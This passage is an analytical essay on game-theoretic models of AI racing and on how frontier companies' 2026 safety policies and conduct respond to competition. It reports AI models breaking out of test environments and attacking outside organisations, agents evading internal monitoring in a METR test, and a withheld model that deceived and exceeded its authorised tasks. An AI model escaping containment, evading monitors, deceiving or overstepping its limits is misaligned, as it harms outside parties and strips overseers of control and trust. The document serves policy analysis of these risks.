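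Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states believe a race is decisive when they are confident about how to build the technology. By that standard, many leaders of the top AI laboratories believe this race is decisive, since they expect today's methods to keep working. The American lead is also small, and both countries can see roughly how large it is, so current conditions are close to the worst combination in this model.

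In both models, however, each side chooses its safety level once and never sees how the other responds. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Secrecy then makes breaking a slowdown more rewarding, because a firm that can hide its new capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Knowing a rival's position can prompt a side to sprint, but it also helps that side detect a sprint by the rival. Two governments have more to gain from openness if they already have an agreement to protect.

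### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of three competing American laboratories to estimate how much of the speed of AI development comes from rivalry. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable.

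When the three race, they put half of their computing power into capability research. The period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for all three to maximise their combined payoff, that share is only 0.06%. The period then lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. Progress continues at all largely because total computing power doubles every six months.

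Gan attributes the difference to two forces. The first is competition for a commercial prize. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win it, but its rivals become less likely to win by the same amount, because one of the three will win regardless. The second is the risk each laboratory imposes on its rivals. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but each takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

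Under the common rule, a laboratory accepts another month of delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, just enough to offset the losses from waiting. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 offset the losses from waiting, 0.5 come from ignoring the danger to rivals, and about 7.5 come from the contest.

The two forces also multiply each other, so the share of the added risk attributed to each depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing only the contest cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Keeping the contest but having each laboratory count all the danger it causes cuts it to 33%. The contest therefore accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed first and 39% if it is removed second, for an average of 65%.

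Much of this rests on assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which offers them "for the sake of example". The three companies come from the same example, as does the 40% risk under strict regulation, which Gan uses to set how productive safety research is. He also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, that the prize makes up half of what is at stake, and that the laboratories discount the future by 3% a year. He then sets the contest to be just strong enough that they would choose to spend that half. The model can therefore show only how strong the contest would have to be to make laboratories race this fast.

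The 69-month result depends on all of these inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest explains an average of 44% of the gap. Below about 12%, the model no longer fits the assumed racing speed, because impatience and disregard for rivals alone would push the laboratories past it. Gan notes that the median AI researcher in surveys puts the risk at 5–10%, although the risk from a full-speed sprint should be higher than these general estimates.

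Restraint by a single laboratory achieves much less than a rule for all three, a finding that depends less on the exact numbers than others do. If one laboratory slows to the common share, the other two cut their research only from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

For a similar reason, Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits from September 2026, will not slow the race. The accord leaves every company free to choose its own speed. In the model, if the audits led all three laboratories to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they would put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. The same safety effort under a common rule would reduce it to 4%.

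In this model, publishing every capability finding immediately would also slow the laboratories to the common pace, because no one could get ahead. This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that two level teams are the most dangerous pair, because their teams can still pull ahead by cutting safety. Teams in Gan's model cannot, since each gain goes to everyone at once. Today's publishers of open models fall well short of full and immediate publication, since they release finished models after a delay and keep other research private.

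Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model the race in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Once the number of firms passes a certain point, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Elon Musk has justified his own part in the race in much the same way. However, a firm in the model that can convincingly commit to going slower gives its rivals a reason to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals match only part of the slowdown.

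The players in all these models know the odds and go ahead, so they are accepting a gamble. None of the models includes deaths that a leader knowingly orders. Armstrong and colleagues assign a disaster a payoff of zero, Gan assumes it wipes out what the laboratories own, and Fudenberg and Koh assume it ends two firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about harm to the public. The models show what incentives a race creates for players with given values. The 70% in the two-team example follows from an enmity of 1, and it would take separate evidence to show whether any national leader feels that way.

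### Does safety have to cost speed?

Every one of these models assumes, with good reason, that a developer gives up some speed when it takes more care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it. The paper also argues that racing makes risk evaluation less valuable, because a test is of little use to a developer that can't slow down to act on the result.

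But some safety work improves the product. An assistant that reliably does what its users ask is both safer and easier to sell. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work so thoroughly that a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. Safety training can also make a model less capable, a loss that engineers call the "safety tax". *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance compared with the same model before the training, and its training method aims to avoid any drop. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds artificial text to a model's training data and has only a marginal effect on its general abilities. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt such methods because the safety tax is so small.

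Winter and Bullock (2026) make a similar argument about policy in *Radical Optionality*. They argue that safer development need not be slower, because some measures would reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. For example, they favour governments avoiding heavy regulation now while building the expertise to regulate well later if necessary.

These exceptions are real, but they do not remove the trade-off. Even a ruthless developer will adopt a precaution that has no downside, but competition discourages those that set a developer back, such as months of testing or a decision not to release a finished system. The methods that require little sacrifice also address a narrower problem. *SAVeR$^2$* is about how models respond to malicious requests, and success there is little evidence that a superintelligence could be controlled as easily. Progress in safety can even speed up the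 race. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, the laboratories race faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

A large lead can also reduce the trade-off between safety and winning. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can be completely safe and still win. Fudenberg and Koh describe a leader that races a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower keeps racing throughout, so pausing shrinks the lead.

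This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's argument that a country two years ahead could use part of its lead to work on safety, but the argument depends on how the lagging country reacts. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, finds that a lagging state will wait until it has caught up, provided the two states are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same line of work finds that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. The two-team model cannot show the increased risk under high enmity because in it only the winner can cause a disaster.

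Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's tests are dangerous too. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, and neither state knows its capability, both choose half as much safety at full enmity as they would if only the winner's precautions mattered. This is because each state's own care gives it half as much protection but slows it down just as much.

Delay can prolong a danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that existing systems keep creating risk during a pause if they are already more capable than safety research can handle. Suppose the systems in use carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, and the next generation would add a one-off risk of 40%. Over a year's pause, the existing systems create a risk of about 11%. If safety research in that year cuts the next generation's risk to 20%, the total is about 29%, and the pause was worth it. If it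 cuts that risk only to 35%, the total is about 42%, slightly worse than the 40% from going straight ahead. In Gan's model, if nobody learned anything from safety research, even the common rule would not slow development.

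## Does a danger shared by everyone stop a race?

Nuclear deterrence depends on leaders expecting that if they attack, their own country will be destroyed. Superintelligence might restrain them in a similar way. If losing control of it would kill everyone, including the people who built it, even a government that cares about nobody else has a reason to hold back.

Two recent papers disagree about how much a shared danger discourages racing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of a shared catastrophe makes no difference to when states race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues find that stopping is in the racers' own interest if the catastrophe would be bad enough.

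### Why the catastrophe can cancel out

Tan treats AGI as an investment open to two states. The first to deploy it, the leader, pays the cost. If the AI works, the leader gains its full value and the other state, the follower, gets nothing. If the AI fails, the catastrophe hurts both equally. Let V be the value of the AI, I its cost, D the harm a catastrophe does to each state, and π the chance that the AI works. Then

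leader's payoff = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = −(1 − π)D.

A state would rather lead than follow when leading has the larger payoff. Both payoffs include the same catastrophe term, so it cancels, leaving πV > I. The race to deploy therefore starts once the AI's value, V, exceeds I/π, however large D is.

If AGI costs $1 trillion and has an 85% chance of working, states race to deploy it once it is worth $1.18 trillion. But if a catastrophe would also cost each of them $100 trillion, the leader needs an AGI worth $18.8 trillion to break even. If the AGI is worth $10 trillion, the leader expects to lose $7.5 trillion but deploys it anyway, because it would expect to lose $15 trillion as the follower. Tan calls the range between $1.18 trillion and $18.8 trillion the "suicide region". Making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the top of the range to about $178 trillion but does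 not change the bottom.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a worse war does make a first strike less attractive. A state that holds back in the standoff survives, so waiting is worth zero to it, whereas a state that holds back in the AGI race still suffers if its rival's AI fails.

However, much of this contrast comes from Tan's assumption about the rival. A nuclear state that waits is safe only as long as its rival waits too. In the AGI race, Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, because the model covers the last stage of a race already under way. Tan therefore compares going first with going second, and leaves out the case where neither state goes. A state that thought its rival would wait would expect to lose $7.5 trillion by going and nothing by waiting, so it would wait too.

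Since a worse catastrophe doesn't help in this model, Tan proposes making the winner share its gains. In the example above, if the winner had to give its rival about 48% of them, neither state would deploy earlier than a planner acting for both would choose. Tan also suggests requiring a developer to put down a deposit, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the harm to each state, or $200 trillion here, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay it.

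### When restraint is in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues also model two states, but each can choose to race or to pause. Racing is faster but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Pausing is slower but makes the state's AI completely safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe −C, so C measures how bad a catastrophe is relative to a safe win. In the paper's harshest case, losing without a catastrophe is worth 0.

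In this model, a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first. If two states are level and only one pauses, the paper's formulas give it an 18% chance of winning. Because the careful state sometimes wins, pausing cuts the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, which is enough to stop C from cancelling out.

The paper sorts the results into four "worlds" according to which choices are an equilibrium, meaning that neither state would gain by changing only its own choice. The table gives the values of C that lead to each world, calculated from the formulas for the harshest case with little uncertainty about who will win. A lead of 0.2 is slightly more than the 0.15 in speed that a state gains by racing.

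| World | Equilibrium | States level | One state 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race, or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In subversion, the least familiar of these, a state with a clear lead pauses because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard may then take more risk, because racing while the leader pauses can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

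States restrain themselves more easily when the outcome is less certain or the prize is smaller. For two evenly matched states, if the uncertainty doubles, Trust begins at a C of about 0.8 and Safe Harmony at 2.2. If the loser instead keeps 30% of the value of winning, Trust begins at 0.8 and Safe Harmony at 5.9.

The model assumes that a state that pauses and then wins faces no risk, which favors pausing. It also lets each state choose only once, and only between a full pause and a race. The 15% figure is based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and the paper acknowledges that such estimates are very uncertain.

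Nobody has measured C for any head of government. Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. But in *The Selfish Moratorium*, their plain-language account of the paper, they say current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to be worth the risk.

### One example that gives both answers

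An invented example can produce both results. As before, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later, which is worth 0.5. For simplicity, a state that pauses while its rival races always loses.

If both states race, the total risk depends on whether the second racer adds danger. If only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, the world faces a single 15% risk however many states race. If each racing state creates its own independent 15% risk, the chance that both avoid disaster is 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, so the total risk is 27.75%. The table shows one state's expected payoff.

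| This state's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| Race, single shared risk | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |
| Race, separate risks | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.36125 − 0.2775C |

With a single shared risk, a state facing a racing rival gets −0.15C from pausing and 0.425 − 0.15C from racing. The C terms cancel, so racing is better by 0.425 whatever the value of C, which is Tan's result. But if the rival pauses, racing is better only when 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, which means C must be below about 2.33. Below that threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the game is a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to pause if the other does.

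When the risks are separate and the rival races, racing too raises the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 27.75%. Racing is then better than pausing only if its expected gain, 0.36125, is more than the added expected loss, 0.1275C, so C must be below about 2.83. Above that, pausing is best whatever the rival does, as in Roussel and colleagues' Safe Harmony.

So the two papers disagree mainly about whether a state adds to the danger by racing against a state that is already racing. In Tan's model the second racer adds nothing, but even a small increase could change whether racing is worthwhile. If the second racer raised the total risk from 15% to 16%, racing would no longer be worthwhile once C was above 42. If it raised the risk to 20%, the limit would be 8.

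Assuming a single shared risk makes sense if the first superintelligence ends the race, either because its owner uses it to stop all the others or because it destroys everyone. Assuming separate risks makes more sense if AI systems can escape control while both states are still developing them. One state's racing might also push its rival to take more risks, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, which would raise the rival's 15%. A second racer probably adds some risk, so Tan's result is best treated as an extreme case. It still nearly holds for a leader with a C of 3 or 4 who believes that one more racer hardly changes the odds.

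Which side of these limits a leader falls on depends on how bad they think defeat is compared with extinction. A leader who thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as extinction has a C of zero. Armstrong and colleagues call this full enmity; a C of 2.33 corresponds to an enmity of 0.3. Compton, the physicist consulted about the first atomic test, was at the opposite extreme. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

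### How sure a state has to be of its rival

In a trust dilemma, each state has to guess what the other will do. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. They therefore think that even quite unreliable ways of checking on a rival could support an agreement.

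The 11% comes from payoffs chosen for illustration. In the example with one shared risk, a state needs to be 81% sure that its rival will pause if C, the size of the catastrophe, is 3, 27% sure if C is 10, and 9% sure if C is 30. C matters here even though the risk is fully shared, because the state is no longer certain that its rival will race.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would still race. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of extinction, but that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will. It considers China building superintelligence as bad as extinction, so it builds. It would stop if its leaders thought an agreement had cut the chance of China going ahead to below 10%.

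Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, present a model from the research organisation RAND that contains both kinds of dilemma. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. Arriving first is worth A and arriving second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both pay an expected cost c from the added danger. A country that doesn't accelerate has a chance x, less than one half, of beating one that does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

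(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a trust dilemma, which they call a coordination game, if c is larger. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. If A is 1, B is 0 and x is 0.2, this gain is 0.3, so the countries have a reason to cooperate only if c is above 0.3.

When a rival accelerates, c cancels out, as D does for Tan, because in both models the first country to accelerate creates all the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second country's acceleration made a catastrophe more likely.

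They also let the countries develop AI over many rounds, each with some chance of producing AGI. Until AGI arrives, both countries earn money from ordinary progress. If AGI is a long way off and careful development earns more than a crash programme, countries can hold back even when the gain from racing is larger than c. Suppose that gain exceeds c by 0.2. To make up for the difference, careful development has to earn only 0.02 more per round if the chance of AGI each round is 10%, but 0.2 more if the chance is 50%.

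Tan, like Emery-Xu and colleagues, expects a state that can see its rival's position to be careful if the rival is far off and reckless if the rival is close. In both Tan's model and RAND's, restraint is therefore hardest near the end of the race, when the AI is also most dangerous.

Other models suggest that danger restrains competitors under some conditions. According to Gan, two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model race forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high enough risk want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. But when they can't monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will give up first. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) begins with a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that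 cooperation becomes possible when the game includes existential risks that build up over time.

The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses payoffs close to those in the example here. It calculates that a 10% risk is enough to create a trust dilemma if extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good. In the example, a 5% risk is enough, because two states that pause still have a chance of winning safely later, whereas the post assumes they get nothing. Its author adds in a comment that if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe and the risk is high enough, mutual pausing becomes the only equilibrium.

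### When leaders disagree about the risk

So far, both leaders in the example have agreed on the risk. Real leaders are unlikely to agree, because experts disagree widely about it. The next table shows how the limits on C change with how risky a leader believes racing is.

| Believed risk of racing | Racing pays against a pausing rival if C is below | With separate risks, racing pays against a racing rival if C is below |
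|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 49.5 |
| 5% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 15% | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Suppose both leaders have a C of 10, but one believes the risk is 15% and the other believes it is 1%. The less worried leader races whatever the other does. The more worried leader also races if they think the risk is shared, since holding back would not make anyone safer. If they think each racer adds a separate risk, they pause and let the other state go ahead alone. Either way, one sceptical leader prevents a mutual pause, even if both consider extinction equally terrible.

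The sceptic in this example accepts a gamble they consider small. A leader who thinks the risk is zero has no limit on C, and takes a risk they haven't examined.

Leaders may also trust their own engineers more than the rival's. Tan shows that the cost of a catastrophe, D, then no longer cancels out and instead encourages racing. The advantage of leading over following grows by D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of success. If a state thinks its AI is five percentage points more likely to work, and a catastrophe would cost it $100 trillion, the advantage grows by $5 trillion. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, it would grow by $50 trillion. Tan calls this increase the "saviour premium". Because of it, the leaders most worried about extinction can be the most eager to race.

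Underestimating its own risk can also turn a state's trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Take two states with a C of 3, each with a true risk of 15%. Each would pause if the other did. But if each believes its own risk is only 10%, racing against a pausing rival seems worth 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 from pausing. Both then want to race even if they trust each other completely.

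### Whose deaths count

A leader who cares only about their own citizens still has a strong reason to fear extinction, because it would kill all of them. Whether that fear is enough to stop a race depends on how many of those citizens the leader expects would die in a defeat.

If an American president expected a safe Chinese victory to kill 100 million of the country's 340 million people, and a safe American victory to kill nobody, extinction would kill 240 million more Americans than defeat, and winning would save 100 million. The president's C would therefore be 2.4, barely above the point where the example becomes a trust dilemma. C would be 79 if the president counted all 8 billion people equally, and 33 if the president counted only Americans but expected defeat to kill 10 million of them.

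So caring only about one's own country leads to racing mainly when leaders also expect defeat to be disastrous. A president who expects a Chinese victory to mean only lost influence and a weaker economy should be cautious for selfish reasons alone, assuming the president weighs deaths consistently.

Tan's planner acts for both states, so it counts the losses each would suffer in a catastrophe. A state that weighs only its own losses deploys too early, for the same reason as the laboratories in Gan's model. But even the planner leaves out everyone outside the United States and China. They make up a little under four-fifths of the world's population and would bear the same risk without any say in the race or any share of the prize.

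A danger that everyone shares equally at least gives every leader a personal reason to avoid it, but some disasters might not be global. Abraham and colleagues point out that one country might be able to push more of the risk onto others. For instance, a government that expected to protect its own population from an engineered disease would have a low C for that disaster even if hundreds of millions of people died elsewhere.

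### Would a smaller disaster slow the race?

Some writers expect that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would frighten governments into cooperating, much as the Chernobyl accident changed attitudes to nuclear power. Tan gives three examples: a trading program that causes a financial crash, an AI that cuts off power to hospitals while balancing the electricity grid, and a terrorist group that uses AI to create a new disease. Tan argues that such events would not slow the race by themselves. Leaders would conclude that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the decision whether to race. If each state believed its own AI was safer, the saviour premium would speed the race up.

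Tan supports this by pointing out that competition between the United States and China intensified in 2024 and 2025, while experts were warning of extinction. This is weak evidence, because the same thing would have happened if leaders had heard the warnings and not believed them. Dean Ball's description of the White House in 2025 fits that explanation.

A disaster would also change leaders' estimates of how likely AI is to fail, and those estimates do not cancel out even in Tan's model. Suppose an AGI costs $1 trillion to deploy. If a disaster cut the believed chance of success from 85% to 50%, the AGI's value would have to exceed $2 trillion, rather than $1.18 trillion, for states to race. They would still race if it was worth $10 trillion. The effect is much larger in the example where states can also pause. A leader with a C of 5 who believes the risk is 5% races even if the rival pauses.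 If an accident raises the believed risk to 15%, the same leader will pause if the rival does.

The effect of an AI accident on the race would depend on whose AI had failed. An accident in a Chinese laboratory might persuade Americans that they had to build superintelligence first. An accident in an American laboratory would make it harder for them to believe that their own AI was safer, so the saviour premium would shrink or even turn negative. A disaster that both countries blamed on the technology would help cooperation most, since Abraham and colleagues find that to cooperate they need a shared view of the danger and some way to check on each other.

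Tan allows one exception. A disaster could slow the race if it was bad enough to make governments change the payoffs, for example by imposing liability or forcing the winner to share its gains. Abraham and colleagues mention that accidents caused by haste could also provoke a public backlash that stalls development, in which case racing would no longer be the fastest way to reach superintelligence.

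## Have competing AI companies cut safety?

AI companies already compete for customers, investors and staff, so their conduct is the best real-world evidence on whether rivalry makes developers less careful. One benchmark is how much safety work the same company would do without rivals. Another is how much society would choose, counting everyone who might be hurt.

Proof that AI companies do too little for safety would not prove that a race is the cause. Suppose a company tests each new model for three months. It would test for six if it had no rivals, and a public that counted all the possible losses would want twelve. Competition explains only three months of the nine-month shortfall. The other six would remain even if the company were a monopolist, because it ignores harm to outsiders.

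Nobody can directly observe whether AI companies do less for safety than they would without rivals, or less than society would choose. Every leading developer has rivals, so there is no company without competition to compare them with. What society would choose depends on how dangerous the models are, which experts dispute, and on how long people would be willing to wait for the models' benefits. Spending figures would not settle the question, because a company in a race might hire more safety researchers but give them less time. The remaining evidence is indirect, such as rules that depend on what rivals do, decisions that managers attributed to deadlines, and cases where a company gave up something valuable to be safer.

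### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. In the announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause.

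The condition about overall risk resembles Tan's model, in which a second racer adds nothing to a danger that the first has already created. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 20%. Determined attackers will use the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its own rate to 60% would barely change the total danger. But the public would then face two weakly protected models, and if the rival later fixed its own, OpenAI's would be easier to misuse. The least careful company can thus lead others to weaken their safeguards, though not to its own level.

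Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety policy dropped a requirement to pause training. The original 2023 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited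 a RAND report which found that protecting a model against theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Competition is central to the new policy, though it is not on that list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Yet the policy also states that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of a race that had not yet forced it to choose.

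An appendix to version 3.0 sets out when Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model because of where its competitors stand.

| Anthropic's position | What the appendix requires |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
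| A close competitor that cannot make that argument | No delay |

This policy is close to a trust dilemma, since Anthropic will hold back if it is confident that the others will too. The appendix requires nothing of Anthropic in a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which the race models predict the deepest cuts in safety.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, defined for now as fitting two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. On November 10, 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A week later, the research group Epoch AI rated OpenAI's newest model roughly level with Anthropic's best, so Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead. Under version 3.0 of the policy, crossing the threshold without a clear lead triggers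 closer monitoring, security research and outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but not a pause.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. But the company kept the precautions it had already adopted. In May 2025 it activated safeguards that include filters for content about chemical and biological weapons. It called their cost reasonable and has promised to maintain them whatever other companies do. It also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one, so competitors sometimes copy precautions too. Under their policies, both companies keep the precautions they can sustain alone and make the more burdensome ones depend on what their rivals do. Apparently they would choose more safety if their competitors were careful, which is the closest thing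 we have to an admission that competition reduces it.

### Testing against a deadline

The most detailed account of what a company did, rather than what its policy allows, is a New York Times investigation of September 2026, carried in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

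OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri answered that the company takes every safety report seriously and has slowed some of its AI development, as 杨 (2026) reports in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions earlier reports, from 2025, that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023.

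In October 2026 METR, an outside evaluation group, published the results of a three-week test of the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all, although this kind of training, in which a model learns by trial and reward, shapes much of its behaviour. OpenAI has since begun to monitor every such run of its most capable models.

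The emails show that a company put a release date ahead of a safety concern, but they do not show that competition determined the date. Companies without competitors also have deadlines, although in a market this crowded, other companies' launches probably influence launch dates. OpenAI was also not the only company to have such failures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed a similar incident. Several companies may have made the same mistake within months because they were under the same pressure, or because none of them yet knows how to contain the technology.

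### Models held back

The same companies have also given up sales for safety. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The model was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

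A company that always put speed first would have released the model. But the delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The faults would also have made the model hard to sell, because few businesses would want an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, especially from a company whose models had just attacked Hugging Face. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a dangerous model that sold well.

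OpenAI also paused some training, which is more direct evidence about a race than a delayed release. In August it paused its largest frontier reinforcement learning run without giving a date for resuming it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It also described the original version of its Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. OpenAI paused the run despite being worried about what others would build. In the same briefing, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of the urgency of preparing for similar developments outside the company.

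Anthropic showed its clearest restraint with Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic was withholding it from the public because of safety concerns. In November, Anthropic released the same underlying model as both Fable 5.2, which is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Mythos 5.2, which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research still have to apply to use.

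The American government imposed some of the restraint on Anthropic. In June it placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both off the market, and then worked with the company to strengthen security before they came back, Fortune (2026) reports. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that this turned a supposedly voluntary framework into a de facto licensing system.

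A company also gives up less by restricting a model than by slowing down. Anthropic can sell Mythos to selected customers and use it in its own research, so withholding it from the public need not delay the next model. In the race models, a developer that takes more care over safety is less likely to arrive first. A developer that withholds a finished product loses revenue that would help pay for its next round of computing power, but this is a much weaker test of whether it will put safety ahead of winning.

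Customers and investors punish some kinds of carelessness. A company whose model hacks a stranger's servers can lose contracts, face lawsuits and attract regulators' attention. In September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But customers and investors can't punish risks they can't see. If a company raised the chance of human extinction from 2% to 3%, its customers would notice no difference in the product. Commercial pressure is therefore most effective at preventing smaller, more frequent accidents.

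### Asking for a common limit

If competition makes companies less safe than they would like to be, one would expect them to ask for rules that bind everyone. Many people in the industry asked for such rules in 2026.

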